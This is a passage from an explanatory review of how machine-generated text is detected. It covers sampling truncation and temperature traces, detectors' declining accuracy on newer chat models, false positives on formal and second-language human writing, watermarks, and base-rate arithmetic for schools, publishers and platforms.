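| Top-p | 93 | 77 | 83 |
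| Top-k | 95 | 89 | 89 |
| Pure | 87 | 96 | 92 |
| Mixture | 96 | 95 | 96 |

The mixture solved most of the transfer problem, giving at least 95% accuracy on every setting. A similar change did little for the zero-shot detectors. When Dubois and colleagues replaced the main model's distribution with an average over all 37 settings, the AUROC at *p* = 0.9 rose from 0.890 to 0.919 for Fast-DetectGPT and from 0.973 to 0.978 for Binoculars, but the worst failures remained.

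The classifier trained on pure samples, which keep the tail, was still right 87% of the time on top-p text, so it must have used cues other than the missing tail. The corresponding classifier in the study by Ippolito and colleagues was right only 62% of the time, perhaps because it relied more on GPT-2's mistakes.

When Dubois and colleagues replaced the BBC articles in the test set with news from another collection, the classifier's average accuracy fell to 72%. Only about a tenth of its training texts were news. The researchers conclude that it had mostly overfitted to its human training texts. Mixing sampling settings is therefore not enough, because a detector also has to recognize kinds of human writing it has never seen.

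### TempTest and the trace of rescaling

Kempton, Burrell and Cheverall built TempTest to detect a side effect of sampling that does not depend on how good the model is. After sharpening or truncating the distribution, the sampler rescales it separately at each token, by an amount that varies with the context.

At a temperature *τ*, the sampler picks token *w* with probability $P(w)^{1/\tau}/D$, where *D* is the sum of $P(v)^{1/\tau}$ over the whole vocabulary. TempTest averages the following quantity over the *n* tokens of a text:

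$$\text{TempTest} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\log D_t - \left(\frac{1}{\tau}-1\right)\log P(w_t \mid \text{text so far})\right].$$

Each term is the logarithm of the token's probability under pure sampling divided by its probability under temperature sampling. If both sources are equally common, a negative total means that temperature sampling is the more likely source, so zero is a natural threshold. Fast-DetectGPT's score has no such built-in threshold.

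In the cat example at a temperature of 0.5, *D* is 0.25 after "The cat sat on the" and 0.87 after "licked its". "Mat" scores −0.50 and "roof" +1.85. "Paws" scores only −0.07, although the model gives it more than twice the probability of "mat". Picking the most likely word from many reasonable options is much stronger evidence of sharpening than picking a word that was almost certain anyway. Average log-probability wrongly ranks "paws" as the stronger evidence, because "paws" raises the average more than "mat" does.

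Kempton and colleagues tested TempTest on 50-token passages that five models generated at a temperature of 0.8. With the generator's own probabilities, TempTest had an average AUROC of 0.945, compared with 0.936 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.813 for average log-probability. Its lead was larger on Llama 3.1, the newest of the five. When the probabilities came from other models instead of Llama 3.1, TempTest averaged 0.815 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.809. On text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two detectors tied at 0.791. A wrong guess at the temperature made little difference.

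The derivation separates temperature sampling from pure sampling, but it does not prove that human writing resembles pure sampling. Kempton and colleagues state that only intuition and their experiments support that step. They also warn that, in practice, developers might stop using temperature and top-k sampling.

For top-p sampling, they describe the trace of rescaling as very small because *D* becomes the mass of the nucleus, which is close to *p* at most positions. Most of the information is therefore in the tokens the sampler could not have picked. Top-k sampling leaves a clearer trace because its retained mass varies more between contexts.

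### Text from newer models

Kempton, Drobnyi and colleagues argue that zero-shot detectors worked well on chat models because instruction tuning caused a head bias, which developers have since reduced. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.96 on text from GPT-3.5, 0.79 on GPT-4 and 0.63 on GPT-5.4, which was current in early 2026. Binoculars scored 0.69 on GPT-5.4, 0.63 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.54 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer texts used each company's default sampling settings, and the detectors received only the first 200 tokens. The older and newer texts differ in length and prompting, so the size of the decline is approximate.

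Some of the signal remains, but averaging hides it. Kempton and colleagues sorted tokens into 50 groups according to the internal state of a small model, OPT-125m, as it read the preceding text. On average, GPT-5.4's tokens had a higher log-probability than human ones (−3.05 against −3.22). In some groups the order was reversed, and the differences between groups were larger than the difference between human and machine, so a log-probability of −3 can be typical of machine text in one context and human text in another.

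The remedy is to learn from labeled examples what scores human and machine texts usually get in each kind of context, then add up the log-likelihood ratios. This raised the AUROC of a simplified Fast-DetectGPT on GPT-5.4 from 0.63 to 0.85. A version of DMAP with narrower bins near the unlikely end of the distribution, to capture tail words, improved from 0.69 to 0.94. The corrected detectors are no longer zero-shot, since they need training examples from each generator, and they improved less on kinds of text absent from the training set.

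### Formal human writing as a false signal

A score that treats predictable text as machine-generated also misclassifies predictable human writing. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, calls a text's predictability under a language model its typicality. He compared formal with informal human writing and measured how often each score ranked the formal text as more machine-like, where 0.5 means no preference.

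| Score | Formal text ranked as more machine-like |
|---|---|
| Average logarithm of the rank | 0.907 |
| GLTR's share of top-ranked words | 0.870 |
| Average log-probability | 0.675 |
| Binoculars | 0.454 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.328 |

The first three scores misread formal writing as machine text, but Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which are also zero-shot detectors, did not. Smirnov explains the difference with the likelihood ratio. A score based on predictability alone approximates only the probability that a machine would write the text and ignores the probability that a person would. Comparing each word with its alternatives partly restores the second probability. When he moved a plain log-probability score towards the Fast-DetectGPT form in small steps, its tendency to flag formal text fell steadily from 0.78 to 0.51.

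Trained classifiers had the same fault. An ELECTRA model, similar in size to BERT-Base, gave the median formal essay by a native English speaker a 99.5% chance of being machine-written. Smirnov found that the model's representations already separated human from machine writing before any training on labeled examples. This initial separation accounted for about three quarters of the finished detector's above-chance performance on generators it had not seen. Training mostly strengthened an existing sensitivity to typical prose.

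Correcting the grammar of essays by non-native writers, without changing their content, raised the classifier's estimated probability that a machine wrote them by 0.15 to 0.21, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. At matched length, 74% to 98% of the output from commercial models of 2025 was also more predictable than the median text by a professional human writer.

A predictable writer uses fewer unlikely words, so typicality overlaps with the missing tail. But if the generator's probabilities are available, a test for words outside the nucleus should be fairer to such a writer than an average is. The test would wrongly flag a person who wrote 500 tokens without any such words. For someone who chose them only 2% of the time, about half the usual rate at *p* = 0.95, the chance of that is about one in 24,000.

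For detectors without that access, Smirnov found a trade-off between catching text from unfamiliar generators and treating human writers fairly. When set to catch 90% of text from unfamiliar generators, the ELECTRA detector flagged 69% of formal human writing from a collection it had not trained on. Across 56 available detectors, those that worked best on new generators tended to flag formal human writing most often. None of the training methods, thresholds or combinations of detectors he tried removed the problem without reducing detection of machine-generated text. Adding labeled examples of formal human essays to the training data reduced the share of such essays flagged from 68% to 42%, but some versions of the detector then flagged more writing by other groups.

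## Chat models and detectors in use

Most of the evidence so far comes from open models that researchers ran with sampling settings they chose. Claude, ChatGPT and similar assistants run on their makers' servers, and the makers choose the sampling method. The assistants' further training also makes their text predictable before any truncation.

### Sampling settings in current products

Developers who use a commercial model through its programming interface (API) used to set the temperature, top-p and top-k with each request, but Anthropic has withdrawn most of that choice. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request to Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, can fail if it includes any of these settings. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any value other than the default. In the reference for its programming library, Anthropic lists top-p and top-k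 as deprecated because models released after Claude Opus 4.6 do not support them.

According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a product page from Amazon's cloud service, the model's temperature must be 1 and its top-p must be at least 0.99 and below 1, unless the developer leaves them unset. For the version released in September, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 0.99 as the only top-p value allowed. Neither model supports top-k.

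OpenAI's restrictions depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. According to a user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on the company's developer forum, reasoning models generally allow no sampling settings, but GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is "none". OpenAI offers that effort level on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If the same rule holds for the GPT-6 models, developers cannot change top-p on Astra.

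These limits leave the model's distribution almost intact. At a top-p of 0.99, only 0.8% of human tokens fall outside the nucleus, so about one in five human texts of 200 tokens would contain no such token. The limits apply to what developers may request, so they do not show what cutoff, if any, a company uses when a developer does not set one or when someone uses the company's own chat app.

An outsider who knew the exact value of *p* still could not rebuild the nucleus, because the next-token distribution depends on everything the model has read, including the company's instructions, the user's prompt and the model's own reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons first, and Haiku 5.5 does so by default. Developers who use Haiku 5.5 get at most a summary of that reasoning. A teacher with only the finished essay has none of this text, so only the provider could run the white-box test for tokens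 outside the nucleus.

People who run open models on their own computers can still choose any sampling setting. The missing tail therefore matters most for detecting text from open models, where a detector may have access to the probabilities of the model that wrote the text.

### How further training narrows the choices

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many continuations a model effectively considers at each step. Ari Holtzman also led the work that introduced top-p sampling. Their measure, the branching factor, is the exponential of the average entropy per token:

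$$B = \exp\left(\frac{H}{N}\right),$$

where *H* is the entropy of the model's whole output and *N* is its length in tokens. Like perplexity, it can be read as a number of equally likely tokens. In the cat example, the distribution after "The cat sat on the" has a branching factor of 5.1, and the one after "licked its" has a factor of 1.4.

Yang and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on exam questions, news writing, stories and other tasks. They drew 50 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. Instruction tuning cut the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens, by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of an answer, it sometimes fell from about 12 to 1.2. A model that gives one token a probability of 0.96 has roughly that branching factor. Truncation hardly matters there, because pure sampling would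 nearly always pick the same token.

Instruction tuning mattered more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt, but the stage of tuning with the largest effect varied. Yang and colleagues tested OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published intermediate versions, on story writing. In the 7-billion-parameter model, training on example answers lowered the branching factor by 42%, and training on people's preferences between answers lowered it by 21%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the same stages lowered it by 15% and 26%.

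A few words can set off much of the narrowing. In another experiment, the base model Llama-3-70B wrote the answers, but a much smaller instruction-tuned model supplied the next word whenever the base model gave no word a high probability. The base model's branching factor then dropped quickly. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that base models can already write in the predictable style of an assistant, and that tuning mostly steers them into it with openings such as "Sure".

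Yang and colleagues also found that the branching factor fell as outputs got longer, even in base models. But Cao and colleagues found that the entropy of base models rose as they processed their own text. The difference probably comes from truncation, since Yang and colleagues sampled with a top-p of 0.9, which removed the rare tokens that Cao and colleagues blame for the rise.

#### Does truncation still change anything?

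If a model has few plausible continuations, cutting off the tail of its probability distribution should make little difference. Yang and colleagues tested this with science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The table gives accuracy at a temperature of 1, with and without top-p sampling.

| Model | *p* = 0.9 (%) | *p* = 1 (%) | Loss without truncation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
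| Llama-3-70B, base | 72.0 | 63.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama-3-70B, instruction-tuned | 77.5 | 75.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 47.0 | 37.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 57.5 | 50.5 | 7.0 |

The large instruction-tuned model does almost as well without truncation. The small one still loses seven points, which is close to its base version's loss, given margins of about five points on each figure. The claim that tuned models are insensitive to sampling settings therefore holds better for large models than for small ones. These results also come from exam answers, and essays leave more room for choice.

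Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026), in *Before and After Temperature*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 500 open-ended creative writing prompts and counted how many tokens it takes to reach 95% of the probability. At the most predictable tenth of positions in each response, it took about one token at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.8, and about 131 at 1.5. The figure for 1.5 is probably far too low, because 88% of the tokens drawn at that temperature were outside the 200 candidates the researchers recorded. Three human raters and two AI judges ranked the text written at 1.5 last on nearly every prompt, so raising the temperature that far brought back unlikely words but made the writing worse.

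#### A thin tail without truncation

Narrowing can produce much the same evidence as a missing tail. If training changed the cat distribution exactly as a temperature of 0.5 would, the branching factor would fall from 5.1 to 2.7, and the combined probability of "roof", "moon" and "treaty" would fall from 0.08 to 0.01. If people still chose such words 8% of the time, the model would use them an eighth as often, even under pure sampling. By the earlier calculation, a detector with access to the model's probabilities would need only about 100 tokens to catch 80% of such texts while flagging 1% of human ones.

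When the model can still write tail words such as "roof", the detector has to count them, but the evidence still grows with the length of the text.

### The Pythia experiment

To find out why text from Mistral Instruct and ChatGPT overuses likely words, Kempton and colleagues fine-tuned three small Pythia base models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, on OASST2, a public collection of questions and answers written by people. They made three versions of the collection, one with the original human answers and two with answers rewritten by Llama 3.1 8B, at temperatures of 1 and 0.7.

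Each fine-tuned model then wrote text by pure sampling, and OPT-125m supplied the probabilities for the histograms. Only the model trained on answers sampled at 0.7 overused likely words, and those answers were the most head-biased of the three training sets. The bias had passed from the data into the new model's own probabilities. The model trained on Llama's answers at a temperature of 1 showed no such bias, so machine-written training data alone did not cause it.

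A sampling setting can thus leave a trace in text that a different model writes later, even when that model samples without sharpening or truncation. Kempton and colleagues point out that developers commonly fine-tune models on answers sampled at a reduced temperature. If top-p sampling has the same effect, a model trained on truncated answers would learn to give tail words too little probability, but the experiment did not include such answers.

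The histogram of the human answers dropped far more steeply at the unlikely end than that of other human writing, so people answering questions seem to use very unlikely words even less than people writing news. All the fine-tuned models, including the one trained on human answers, used fewer surprising words than the original Pythia. Instruction tuning may therefore thin the tail partly because helpful answers are plain. The experiment covered small models and one collection of answers, and it left out training on human preferences, which Yang and colleagues found to narrow models further.

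### Detectors tested on formal and edited writing

Predictability is the strongest signal in chat-model text, but it is also common in careful human prose. Smirnov measured the resulting false positives with detectors that anyone can download. At its default threshold, his ELECTRA detector flagged 33.5% of *New York Times* journalism and 70% of formal essays by native English-speaking students. It flagged under 5% of his reference set, a collection of people's answers to questions.

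Thresholds can make such a detector seem far safer than it is, because a false-positive rate measured on one collection of human writing may be off by a factor of 50 for another. When Smirnov set the threshold of a widely used public detector, chatgpt-detector-roberta, to flag 1% of his reference texts, it flagged 56% of the formal essays. At a 5% setting, the strongest public detectors flagged between 71% and 98% of them.

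The ELECTRA detector flagged 40% of formal essays at the 1% threshold but only 5.5% at a threshold set to catch 90% of machine text of a familiar kind. A school that knows which generator its students use and has recent samples from it can therefore do much better than one that uses the default setting.

Machine text can also avoid detection by being less typical. Smirnov raised the generator's temperature and found that 86 of 100 texts the detector had caught now passed as human. But very high temperatures make text odd enough for the detector to flag it again. Anthropic's limits on temperature prevent this method on its newer models, but anyone with an open model can still use it.

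Kempton and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 text through DIPPER, a model built to paraphrase machine text so that it evades detectors. The histograms became slightly flatter but stayed clearly different from those of human text. These histograms cover large collections of text, so a single paraphrased essay would be much harder to judge.

Correcting grammar, as a student might with a grammar checker, can make human writing look more machine-generated to a detector. Smirnov found that correcting grammar raised the machine score about three times as much for people writing in a second language as for fluent native writers. He notes that earlier audits repeatedly found higher false-positive rates for second-language writers.

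Smirnov acknowledges that companies selling detection may do better than these public tools, since they can recalibrate on formal essays they have collected. A customer can check this only by testing the service on human writing similar to what it will be used on. Detection services also need new training examples whenever a new model comes out.

### Watermarks

A provider can also deliberately watermark its text, usually by using a secret key to favor some plausible tokens over others. This leaves a statistical pattern that only someone with the key can find. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text in a machine-readable way, and Anthropic has begun to do so, as Campus Technology reported in *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026). Claude models launched since August 2, 2026 have supported marking from launch, and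 the company is adding it to older models.

Anthropic warns that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not reliably carry the mark when a developer changes the temperature, top-p or top-k. If the mark depends on choices among plausible tokens, predictable text must also carry less of it, because a model with a branching factor close to 1 has few plausible tokens to choose from.

United Nations University lists other limits. Heavy editing, paraphrase or translation may remove the watermark, and the code of practice that accompanies the Act excludes passages shorter than 200 tokens. But the university considers false alarms on human writing less likely than people often assume, because watermarked text is a small part of what a model could plausibly write. That would be a major advantage over detectors that rely on predictability, because a formal writer is no more likely than anyone else to match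 a secret pattern.

Anthropic does not present the mark as definitive proof of authorship, and it warns that a person who quotes Claude may reproduce the mark. Anthropic gives selected enterprises access to its detection tool, so most teachers and editors cannot use it. A text with no mark may come from a person, an open model or another company's model.

### What a false-positive rate means in practice

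The share of flagged texts that people wrote depends on three numbers. These are the share of texts that are machine-written (*b*), the share of machine texts that the detector catches (*r*) and the share of human texts that it wrongly flags (*f*):

$$\text{human share of flagged texts} = \frac{(1-b)f}{(1-b)f + br}.$$

In one hypothetical example, a class of 30 students each hand in ten essays a year. Machines wrote 30 of the 300 essays, and the detector catches 27 of those. In another, machines wrote 200 of the 10,000 articles in a news feed, and the detector catches 180. The last two rows of the table use the ELECTRA detector's false-positive rates on formal human writing when it catches 90% of machine text. The first of these rows is for text from a familiar generator, and the second is for text from an unfamiliar one.

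| False-positive rate | Human essays flagged (class) | Human share of flags (class) | Human articles flagged (feed) | Human share of flags (feed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 1% | 10 | 5% |
| 1% | 2.7 | 9% | 98 | 35% |
| 5.5% | 15 | 35% | 539 | 75% |
| 69% | 186 | 87% | 6,762 | 97% |

At the same 1% false-positive rate, one in 11 of the detector's flags is wrong in the class and one in three is wrong in the news feed, because machine text is rarer in the feed. To keep human texts below 5% of flagged texts, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.5% in the class and 0.1% in the feed.

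An honest student's risk of being falsely flagged grows over the year. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays, a student who writes ten has about a 10% chance of at least one false flag, and at 5.5% the chance is 43%. These figures assume that errors are independent, but they recur for students whose natural style is formal and predictable. Most students would therefore have less risk than the figures suggest, and a few would have far more. For the same reason, a second flag on the same student adds little evidence, even if it comes from another detector that responds to the same predictability.

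### Schools, publishers and platforms

Schools have a reasonable case for using detectors. People are poor at recognizing machine text without tools, and when teachers rely on intuition, nobody measures their errors. A detector gives the same essay the same score no matter who wrote it. Detectors also work best on long, unedited answers from common chat models, which are what a hurried student is likely to submit.

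The case against detectors is stronger when a flag leads directly to punishment. The accused student cannot inspect the evidence, because a classifier's score does not point to any particular word or source. False flags fall hardest on careful writers and on people who corrected their English, while a student who paraphrases a model's text or uses an open model at a higher temperature may escape detection. A flag can reasonably prompt a teacher to ask for drafts or discuss the essay with the student, but it cannot support a finding of misconduct on its own.

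A school can also test a detector before relying on it, using essays that students wrote before chat assistants existed, which are known to be human-written. If the detector flags none of 600 such essays, the school can be about 95% confident that it wrongly flags fewer than 0.5% of human-written essays, the level the class example requires. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 3,000 essays with no flags. The result applies to current essays only if the old ones resemble them in subject, length and level of English.

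Publishers receive the kind of formal, corrected prose that detectors misjudge most often, but their archives give them plenty of older human writing for setting a threshold. If a journal lets authors polish their English with a chat model, a detector that responds to polished English will flag permitted work along with fabricated papers, and editors would do better to check the references and data.

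Platforms have the least favorable numbers for judging individual posts, but they can use detectors to estimate totals. If a detector flags a share *F* of all texts, the machine-written share is approximately

$$b = \frac{F - f}{r - f}.$$

Suppose a platform uses a detector to estimate what share of its posts are machine-written, and the detector flags 12% of posts and catches 90% of machine text. If the false-positive rate is 5.5%, about 8% of the posts are machine-written. If the rate is 1%, the estimate is 12%, and if it is 10%, the estimate is only 2.5%. The estimate involves no accusation against individual users, but its accuracy depends heavily on how well the platform knows the false-positive rate for its own users. A platform that removes or demotes single posts needs other evidence as well, such as hundreds of accounts posting at the same moment, which would also justify action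 against coordinated human spam.
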